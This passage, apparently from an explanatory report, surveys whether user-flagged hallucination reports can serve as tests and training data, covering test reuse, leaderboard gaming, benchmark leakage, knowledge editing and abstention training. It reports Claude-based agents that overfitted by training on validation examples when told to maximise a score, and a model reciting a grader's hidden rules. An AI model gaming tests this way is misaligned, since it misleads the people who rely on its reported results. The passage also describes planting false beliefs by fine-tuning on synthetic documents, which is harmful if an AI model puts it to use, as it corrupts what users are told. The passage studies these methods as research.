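The final sheet, produced by the vote, scores about 60%, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions. The best of the 100 random sheets would score only about 54%. With 1,000 sheets, the vote scores about 79% and the best random sheet about 55%.

Hiding the answers to a test does not by itself prevent overfitting. An attacker can overfit to the test using only the scores, although nobody builds a chatbot this way.

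Companies face the same temptation on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues objected that some large companies could try several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a study of leaderboards, cites their paper in calling for rules against overfitting on such sites.

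Scores also vary between runs of the same test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch post to track changes to it. OpenAI first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test. Within hours it changed them to 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening it had restored the original figures. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the original figures and 79% lower in the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most of its tests have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the tools around it and the run. That is large relative to a rate of 2% or 4%. The episode doesn't prove that OpenAI picked flattering runs, since it lowered the rates for both models and then reversed the change.

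### How much reuse has mattered

The best-known evidence on reuse comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing programs on the same test images from two collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They divided any change in a program's error rate into three parts:

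change = effect of reuse + difference in difficulty + chance.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, far more than chance would explain. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for a drop of about one point.

Reuse of the old test images didn't explain the drop in accuracy either. If researchers had been fitting their programs to those images, the newest programs should have lost the most accuracy, because they had been tuned the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. One of the best ImageNet programs fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the programs hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest new images, the programs scored almost exactly as they had on the old ones.

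A second study from 2019, also by Roelofs and colleagues, covered more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during the competition, and Kaggle uses another part for the final ranking. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that comparing results on the two parts showed little sign of substantial overfitting.

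More recent experiments mostly agree. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. They picked the best combination once with a separate validation set and once with the test set itself. The difference between the two winners' test scores is the inflation caused by tuning on the test set.

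| Task | Examples available | Average inflation for each of eight models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The inflation is smallest where there is the most data, as the formulas predict. Flagged sets may well be small, because someone has to confirm each report, so the upper rows are probably a better guide to how much flagged sets inflate results.

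When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight models on the test, the rankings barely changed. On two of the tasks, one pair of adjacent models with almost equal scores swapped places. When they tuned only one model on the test but not its rivals, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. A developer makes this second kind of comparison when it picks a new model partly by its score on a flagged set and compares it with an older model that predates the set.

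The experiment probably understates the risk in one respect, because random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose the next combination, whereas a developer studies the last result before deciding what to try next.

Bertran and colleagues tested that situation by having agents based on Claude, Anthropic's model, do machine-learning research on eight datasets. The agents trained a model, looked at its validation score and decided what to try next, in some cases for several hundred rounds. The validation scores stayed close to scores on hidden data throughout. When the researchers gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents overfitted. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data, often because an agent had trained on the validation examples.

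They attribute the lack of overfitting in ordinary use to good strategies being short. They had one agent summarise a successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation scores. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A message that short can't encode the quirks of thousands of test examples. When the original agent had overfitted, the fresh agent didn't reproduce its advantage, even with a summary of up to 128 tokens.

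The same reasoning applies to fixes based on hallucination reports. The rule "Penalise wrong answers more than abstentions" fits easily into 32 tokens, and another team could apply it without seeing any reports, but a list of 1,000 corrected birthdays would not fit. If a company's improvement on its flagged set depends on such a list, the company has overfitted in the same way the agents did. Bertran and colleagues did not study hallucination, but a developer could borrow their test by giving a second team a short description of the fix, withholding the reports, and checking whether that team gets the same improvement.

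### Limiting what a test reveals

Developers can keep a test useful for longer by getting less information from it. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method reports a new score only when a model beats the previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best error rate so far is 20%. If the next version has an error rate of 19.4% on the hidden test, the developer still sees 20%. If a later version reaches 18.7%, the developer sees 19%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest step.

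This defeats the attack with random answer sheets, because hardly any of them beat the current best by a full step. An error rate can fall by a full percentage point at most 100 times, which limits how much the developer can learn about the hidden questions. Blum and Hardt prove that, for *k* versions tested on *n* prompts, the error of the reported best score is at most of order (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3), however the developer chooses the versions. This bound depends on *k* only through its logarithm, but it is weak for small tests. With 1,000 prompts and 100 versions, it is 0.23, or 23 percentage points, before any constant factor.

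The Ladder did better in experiments than the guarantee would suggest. Blum and Hardt found that a deliberate attack biased its scores only slightly but soon made an ordinary leaderboard inaccurate. On real entries from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own. Bertran and colleagues went further and told their agents only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, the agents still found models at least as good as those from runs with full scores. So withholding detail need not slow development much.

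In the reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, the developer has an open set of examples to study freely and a second, hidden set. For each new model, the procedure compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns only the score on the open set, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden one. If they differ by more than a threshold, which is a sign of overfitting, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. A company could put half its reports in each set, keeping reports of the same error together.

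These protections weaken when several teams share a test or when the test produces many scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder needs test data in proportion to the number of accounts that submit models. By this reasoning, eight teams at one company, each with its own Ladder on the same flagged set, would need about eight times as many prompts as one team for the same accuracy.

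*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines tests with many scores. A flagged set might have separate error rates for medicine, law, history and sport, and users may weight these subjects differently. A version that is not the best overall can still be the best for someone, so the test has to report many more records than the Ladder would for a single score. Allouah and Duchi prove that the test size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Once that number is of order log *k*, the Ladder loses its advantage, because the test must be as large as one that gives a separate accurate score for every version.

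They also attacked four public language-model tests that each combine five to ten tasks. They submitted up to 32,768 random combinations of two existing models and used the feedback to build a final combination. In one version of the attack, they saw a submission's average score only if it set a new record. In the other, they saw its scores on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them.

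| Result, averaged over the four tests | Average score only | Scores on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and hidden data, at the 90th percentile of trials | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Trials in which the attacker came first on reused data but not on hidden data | 49% | 95% |

Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development comes near this worst case, and no company is likely to test 32,768 versions on a flagged set. But their result is a reason not to assume that the reassuring findings from ImageNet and Kaggle, where one score decided the ranking, also hold for tests that break hallucinations down by subject, severity and reasoning setting.

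A simpler protection is to keep a second private set for the final decision, as Kaggle does. Each release makes that set less reliable, because the result influences what the company tries next. ImageNet's users had no easy way to replace its images, but a company with a popular chatbot receives new reports every day, so it can replace its private set after one or two releases.

### Training on the test or something close to it

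Limiting feedback does not help if the test questions reach the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes this from benchmaxxing, a milder practice in which developers never train on the test questions but write similar ones, copy the test's answer format or guess what its grader rewards. A test set built from flagged hallucinations is vulnerable to both, because even the reports a company keeps out of training share their style, and perhaps their grader, with the ones it trains on.

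Researchers can check for either problem by changing the test slightly and seeing whether scores drop. GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, consists of newly written school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public test. Some families of models did worse on the new problems than on the old ones, but the strongest models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

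Newer models have done worse on a similar check. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming test, and changes their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets these drops as a sign of overfitting. Recht and colleagues' result suggests some caution, because the changed tasks may also be harder.

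Their other evidence is harder to explain away. In one task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test for AI agents, a model has to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but the hidden grading program checks four of them. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges. While solving tasks normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge identified these cases, so a few may be mistakes.

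The researchers also estimated how much leaked questions contribute to scores. They ran their four pretrained models on 20 benchmarks and counted an answer as wrong if the model had reproduced that test question elsewhere without being shown it. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and from first place to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell from 78.0% to 76.5%. This method may overstate the effect, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, but it shows how widely the problem varies between developers. ERNIE's drop of 16.6 points is far larger than the one or two points that Fregonara and colleagues found for tuning on a test without training on it.

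Flagged conversations are private, so they are less likely than a public benchmark to enter pretraining data by accident. The main danger is that the company will train on the same reports it uses for testing. It can keep all reports of the same error in either the training set or the test set. It can also separate whole topics, for example by training on reports about engineers and testing on reports about chemists. A good result would then indicate that the fix works beyond the topic it came from.

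The company can also split the reports by date and test only on those that arrived after training ended. Later reports may still repeat old errors, so the company should remove any that concern a fact in the training reports.

Even when training and test questions are split by topic or date, using the same automatic grader for both can overstate progress. The model may learn to phrase false claims in ways that the grader misses. The measured error rate would then fall on every topic and date, while users met as many errors as before. A company can check for this by having people, or a different model, grade a sample of the test answers.

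### How many fresh reports are enough

New reports also have a selection problem, because they contain only the failures of whichever model was in use. Reports collected while the old model is still in use favour its successor, while those collected after the new model has been released to everyone make it look worse than it is. A company can avoid both biases by giving each model to a random half of its users for a few weeks, pooling the reports, and running both models on all of them. The pool should include an equal number of reports from each model, in case one model's users are quicker to complain.

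Evaluators also need to rerun the old model on the fresh set because the mix of questions changes. After an election, for example, users may flag many errors about new ministers. If the old model erred on 20% of the spring reports and the new one errs on 20% of the autumn reports, nobody can tell whether the model has improved, because the autumn questions may be harder, as the new ImageNet images were.

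Suppose that the old model's error rate on such a set is 20% and the company hopes that the new model's is 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reports needed for each model is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. Here this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900. A fall from 20% to 10% would need only about 200 reports per model, and a fall from 20% to 18% about 6,000.

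The formula treats the two models' answers as independent, as if each model had its own set of reports. When both models answer the same reports, fewer can be enough. Suppose both models fail on 12% of the reports, only the old one fails on another 8%, and only the new one fails on another 3%. The totals are still 20% and 15%, but about 340 reports would be enough, because the company can ignore those on which the models agree. Running each prompt several times would reduce the number further.

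The reports must also be about different errors. If 40 of 900 reports are about Tveit's date of birth, those 40 add little more information than one would. A company that wants 900 separate cases may have to collect several thousand reports.

Readers of a published result need to know the number of cases too. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the Astra system card gives barely any details of OpenAI's internal hallucination test and leaves out the number of items. By the formula above, about 180 prompts per model would be enough to distinguish Sol's 12.2% from Astra's 4.2%. Distinguishing 4.2% from 2%, the two rates OpenAI published for Astra within a day, would take almost 1,000 prompts.

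## Does teaching the right answer fix other facts?

The most direct way to use a confirmed report is to teach the model the right answer. If a chatbot says the engineer Johanne Tveit was born on 14 March 1871, the company can alter the model until it gives the correct date, 2 November 1874. Theory predicts that this won't help with other engineers' birthdays, but not how much the correction will affect answers to other questions about Tveit or facts the model already had right.

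### Editing a single fact

Retraining a large model to change one date is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, a family of methods for changing single facts in a finished model. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Johanne Tveit", "date of birth" and "14 March 1871", and replace the object. Two of the best-known methods, ROME and its extension MEMIT, have two steps:

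1. Locate the layers of the model that contribute most to its answer about the subject.
2. Alter the weights in those layers, which are the numbers that training adjusts, so that the model's internal representation of Tveit now leads to the new date.

Other methods do not change the model's weights. GRACE stores corrections in a separate lookup table, and in-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt.

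Papers on these methods often report success rates near 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, traced much of this success to lenient grading. The usual test feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece as it answers, and ignores anything beyond the length of that answer, which real users would see. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model gave the expected "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

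Yang and colleagues built a test of 19,249 questions from three public collections and edited models to correct the answers they had got wrong. When Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, answered freely, six editing methods corrected 38.5% of its errors on average, compared with about 96% under the usual grading. Across three models, the average correction rate was 38.9% on the original questions and 35.1% on reworded versions, so rewording made fairly little difference.

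Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found less success with rewordings. They objected that older tests included questions models could already answer. Llama2-7B, for example, scored 61% on one test before any editing. So they collected more than 12,000 confirmed hallucinations from each of three models and tried seven editing methods on about 2,000 per model. One method that had scored almost 100% on the older tests corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the models. They also asked about the same facts in other ways, including yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. The methods other than in-context editing improved these answers only slightly or made them worse. Scores could fall because the unedited models had answered some of these versions correctly.

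GRACE was the most successful method in Huang and colleagues' study on the exact questions used for the edits, but it lowered accuracy on other versions of those questions. When Yang and colleagues put ordinary task instructions before each question, GRACE corrected 1.2% of Llama-2's errors. A company that retested only its flagged prompts, word for word, might therefore have chosen GRACE, even though other methods would have helped its users more.

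### Facts that follow from the edited one

If Tveit was born in November 1874, she was 30 in the summer of 1905, not 34. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. They prepared 4,000 edits with about 19 to 27 test questions each. They scored a method only on edits that had worked, using questions about facts the model could state correctly before the edit. A low score therefore means that the edit failed to update related facts or damaged others.

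One example gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows average accuracy for three editing methods on GPT-2 XL.

| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A further fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
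| The new fact, reached through another subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| A fact that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

Edits did carry over to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. The last row is the most worrying for a company that corrects errors, because the edits spoiled most of the neighbouring facts tested. Huang and colleagues saw similar damage. On two of their three models, all but two methods changed more than 60% of the answers to other questions about the edited subject.

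Cohen and colleagues also tested in-context editing, in which the prompt began with "Imagine that" and the new fact. LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 29 points higher on average with this method than after a ROME edit. Evidently, the model could draw many of the right conclusions when the fact was in its prompt that it could not draw when the fact was edited into its weights. This favours search over editing for correcting obscure facts, since search also puts the fact in the prompt.

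These were small models from 2023 or earlier, and ROME did better on the larger ones. Half of the 4,000 edits were deliberately false. A false fact conflicts with other things a model has learned, so a true correction may carry over to related facts more easily.

### Thousands of edits

A company that edits its model after every confirmed report will soon have made thousands of edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 9%, partly because new edits overwrote earlier ones. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%, but it changed most of the models' answers to unrelated questions.

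*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that after 2,000 successive edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, a newer method, models lose the new facts and much of their general language ability. Making all the edits in one batch still works with 10,000 edits, which would suit a company that saves its confirmed reports for the next release. However, under Yang and colleagues' stricter grading, MEMIT corrected fewer than 30% of 1,000 errors even in a single batch.

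Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that repeated edits gradually disrupt a few dominant directions in a model's weight matrices, on which its general abilities depend heavily. Their method, REVIVE, protects those directions and largely preserves general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) also reaches 20,000 edits, by choosing different layers to edit for different facts.

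The number of edits a model can take before its performance degrades means little without a description of the test, because harder tests can lower that number sharply. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces an editing method and tests whether models can use the new facts while following varied instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

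### Teaching a fact through documents

In pretraining, a model usually meets a fact in many different texts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, imitated this by having a model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all consistent with one invented fact. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible.

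One of the 24 invented facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To see whether models would apply this claim, the researchers asked them for smart-oven software, safety rules for commercial bakeries and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents generally gave answers that fitted the false temperature, and they defended it over four turns of argument with another model. AlphaEdit's changes rarely affected answers to such tasks. Prompting did affect the answers, but the prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged. Even training on the documents worked poorly for claims that contradict basic science, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity.

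The variety of the documents contributed a lot to this success. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) supports the same approach. Its models learn facts through stories and questions that need several steps of reasoning, and they use those facts in further reasoning better than models trained with competing methods. After the models had been trained on five successive batches of facts, their accuracy on the earlier batches had fallen only modestly.

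Teaching a model a fact may not change how it uses that fact in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly about the false facts, the models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. The models also played a game in which the card to choose depended on a factual answer. Their choices matched the false facts only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of models trained on truthful documents. A company could similarly find that its model gives Tveit's corrected birthday when asked, but still works out her age from the old one.

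Correcting 1,000 flagged errors by training on documents would also require 40 million documents, at 40,000 per fact. Slocum and colleagues usually taught a model one fact at a time, so their main results don't show what happens when a model has to learn a thousand.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it worse at recalling old ones. They used PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized Google model, and questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

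They first had to find out what the model knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer, and then 16 more answers with some randomness, 170 answers per question in all. They sorted the facts into four groups:

- **Highly known:** the most probable answer was right with all ten sets.
- **Maybe known:** it was right with some sets.
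- **Weakly known:** it was never right, but some of the random answers were.
- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers was right.

They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on the same number of facts from each group and tested the copies on facts outside the training data. The table gives each copy's accuracy when it did best on a validation set (after five to ten passes through the data) and after 50 passes, when it had learned every training example.

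| Training facts | All test facts, best point | All test facts, 50 passes | Highly known, best point | Highly known, 50 passes | Unknown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.7% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% | 2.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% | 3.2% |

After learning a complete set of unknown facts, the model could answer only 3.2% of the other unknown questions, which is close to what the theory of patternless facts predicts. It also got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, though it had answered them reliably before fine-tuning.

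The harm grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. Gekhman and colleagues summarise it as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts).

If half the training facts are unknown to the model and it learns them all, the last term lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy with such a mixture fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% at its best point in training to 38.8% at the end. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, though by less than half as much, so training on where places are could cause errors about who founded a company.

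The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early avoided most of the harm. That helps a developer who wants to teach a style of answering and has accidentally included a few unfamiliar facts in the data, but it doesn't help a company that wants the model to learn Tveit's birthday, because the model had learned only a small fraction of the unknown facts by then.

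Training on "maybe known" facts gave a better result. A model trained on them answered 69.9% of other maybe-known questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for a model trained on highly known facts. The training had improved its recall of things it had already partly learned. This suggests that a company should sort its reports by whether the old model ever answers the flagged question correctly. Corrections to questions it sometimes gets right are promising training examples. For the rest, the company may do better to rely on search or train the model to abstain.

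Gekhman and colleagues used one model and short questions, and 50 passes is a lot of training. Their study is still highly relevant to reported hallucinations, because a set of confirmed errors will contain an unusually large share of facts the model hasn't learned.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that interference between similar facts is a main cause of hallucination after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned small open models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the unknown ones. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

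To find the cause, the researchers invented places and taught a model which country each was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After it had learned a million invented places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak. With a million places named by codes, the drop was at most 4 points.

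If the model had learned to answer without a basis, or had run out of room for facts, the codes should have done about as much damage as the realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues also made names that were part realistic and part code. With 10,000 places of each type, the losses were 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixtures, and 10.3 for fully realistic names.

They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject to an answer. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the effect on its answer about Milan is roughly

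change in the score for "Greece" = learning rate × strength of the push towards "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan.

When a user asks about Milan, the score for "Greece" rises more if the model represents the two places more similarly. After enough such changes, "Greece" can score higher than "Italy". *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding by Sun and colleagues, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Real people and places have realistic names, so corrections from user reports are likely to cause this kind of interference. Teaching a model Tveit's birthday may pose the greatest risk to its knowledge of people with similar names.

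Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is self-distillation. They train the model briefly on known facts, save a copy, and continue training on the full data with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions:

total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × difference from the saved copy's predictions.

The researchers set λ, which controls the strength of the penalty, to 1. The loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the weights themselves did not work nearly as well. The researchers also tried self-distillation on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. Accuracy on known facts ended 1.7 points below its peak, compared with 7.4 points for standard fine-tuning, and the quality of the model's answers didn't suffer.

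This is a promising way to add corrections safely, though the largest model Kaplan and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters. They tested for damage to facts the models had known well, but not whether the models guessed more often about things they had never known, so part of Gekhman and colleagues' suspicion remains open.

### Training only on what the model knows

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested models on that kind of question by asking for biographies of 500 people, many of them obscure. Their method removes facts the model doesn't know from the training answers. They took 3,468 conversations with human-written answers and split each answer into separate claims. For each factual claim, they asked the untrained base model five questions, twice each. They kept the claim if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted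 it on no more than two. Another model then rewrote the answer without the rejected claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

About 79% of the factual claims passed. The table compares Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after training on the original answers and after training on the rewritten ones.

| Result on 500 biographies | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
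| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

By these figures, unsupported claims fell 78%, from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported claims fell by half. Much of the improvement came from the model refusing to answer, so a company would have to decide whether fewer unsupported claims were worth the lost information. On a second test with more varied subjects, the model refused 55 of 500 requests and the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%.

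Becker and colleagues also kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only which factual claims it contained. With known claims only, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% with equal numbers of known and unknown claims and 39.1% with unknown claims only. The model's refusals fell from 214 to 13 and then to 4. Training on unknown facts therefore seems to encourage guessing as well as interfere with old facts. If so, a company that adds hundreds of corrected biographies to its training data could make the model more likely to make up facts in new ones.

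### Storing a false statement with a warning

A company might instead keep the original error in its training data and label it: "The following biography is false. Johanne Tveit was born on 14 March 1871." A model that learns to predict each word of this text also learns to predict the false date after Tveit's name, even though the text looks safe to a human reader.

Slocum and colleagues tested documents marked as false in this way. Models still adopted the claims, except for egregious ones. After training, the researchers also told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, but this only slightly reduced the share of answers that agreed with the invented facts.

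The form of a warning that a training document is false may affect how much a model learns from the document. On the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan described fine-tuning experiments prompted by a paper on "negation neglect". A flat statement that the document was false had little effect. Models took up the claim significantly less when the text attributed it to a known fiction writer or included a credible expert's denial. These are one person's informal experiments, but the explanation offered is plausible: training data contains many texts in which experts dispute a claim, and few that begin with a statement that they are false.

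A company that trains on reports is safest keeping false answers out of any text the model is trained to imitate. It can still use them as the worse answers when it trains a reward model, or in regression tests. The training text should give only the correct date. Even then, replacing a number may not be enough. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models still generated claims that people had been arrested for arson even when the posts gave the uninflated figure of 24, because the misleading wording remained.

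### Where the results fall on the four levels

The table classifies the results by the level at which a fix may hold: (1) the same prompt, (2) a rewording of that prompt, (3) other facts of the same kind, and (4) the general habit of answering. Consequences of a corrected fact count as level 2 because they depend on that fact.

| Method | Highest level with a clear gain | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1 | Fails when the prompt changes |
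| ROME and MEMIT | 2, in part | Few consequences follow, and neighbouring facts suffer |
| Many varied documents about one fact | 2, often including consequences | Costly, and less reliable when the fact has to guide a decision |
| Fine-tuning on unknown facts | 1 | 3.2% accuracy on other unknown facts, and large losses on known ones |
| Self-distillation | 1 | Protects known facts but doesn't supply other missing ones |
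| Fine-tuning on maybe-known facts | 3 | Helps only with facts the model has partly learned |
| Training only on known claims | 4 | Many more refusals and fewer true claims |
| False statements with a plain warning | None | Can teach the false statement |

Among the methods here that teach right answers, only fine-tuning on maybe-known facts clearly improved answers about other facts. Its value to a company depends on how many reported errors involve maybe-known facts. Of the questions in Gekhman and colleagues' collection that PaLM 2-S did not answer reliably, about 30% were maybe known and 47% unknown. The proportions will differ for a newer model and for questions that users flag, but a company can measure them by asking its old model each flagged question many times.

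## Does training a model to hold back when unsure carry over to new subjects?

A company with 1,000 confirmed reports of hallucinations about little-known engineers could use them to train its model to abstain when unsure, without teaching it any facts about those engineers. Becker and colleagues' model made fewer false claims in biographies after training on varied conversations, which suggests that learning to abstain might carry over to new subjects.

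### How the choice of measure changes the gain

Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right. After training, it answers only 75 of them and gets 65 right.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 70% | 65% | 5 points lower |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 30% | 13.3% (10 of 75) | 56% lower |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | 30% | 10% | 67% lower |

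A developer could truthfully describe this as a small loss of accuracy, a cut in errors of more than half, or a cut in errors of two-thirds. If the model's other answers did not change, its 25 abstentions replaced 20 errors and 5 correct answers.

The last measure, the share of all questions answered wrongly, improves even if a model abstains at random. If the original model skipped 25 of the 100 questions at random, it would on average get 52.5 right and 22.5 wrong. The share answered wrongly would fall by a quarter, but the error rate among attempted answers would stay at 30%. A fall in the error rate among attempted answers is therefore better evidence that a model abstains on the right questions.

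### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced an early method that chooses its targets by what the model gets wrong:

1. The untrained model answers every question in a training set.
2. The researchers separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
3. They add "I am sure" to the correct answers in the first group and "I am unsure" to those in the second.
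4. They fine-tune the model on both groups.

A variant substitutes an expression of uncertainty for the answer to each question the model got wrong. This seems safer for a company because the standard version still trains the model on unfamiliar facts, which can damage what it already knows.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with R-Tuning and with ordinary fine-tuning on half of the subject areas in two question collections, then tested them on both the familiar and the new areas. The score they used is higher when a model's most confident answers are correct. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons in the familiar areas and in four of six in the new ones. In the new areas, the largest model, LLaMA-13B, gained most, scoring 77.3 against 64.1 on one collection and 77.4 against 67.4 on the other. The 7-billion-parameter version scored lower with R-Tuning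 than with ordinary fine-tuning on one collection. These early results support transfer to new subjects but don't show that it is dependable.

Whether a model learns to abstain when unsure depends on which training questions have "I don't know" as the target answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three versions of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. The version trained only on correct answers made up answers to unfamiliar test questions. The version trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. The third version had the same number of "I don't know" targets, but assigned regardless of familiarity, and it abstained about as often on questions it knew as on those it didn't.

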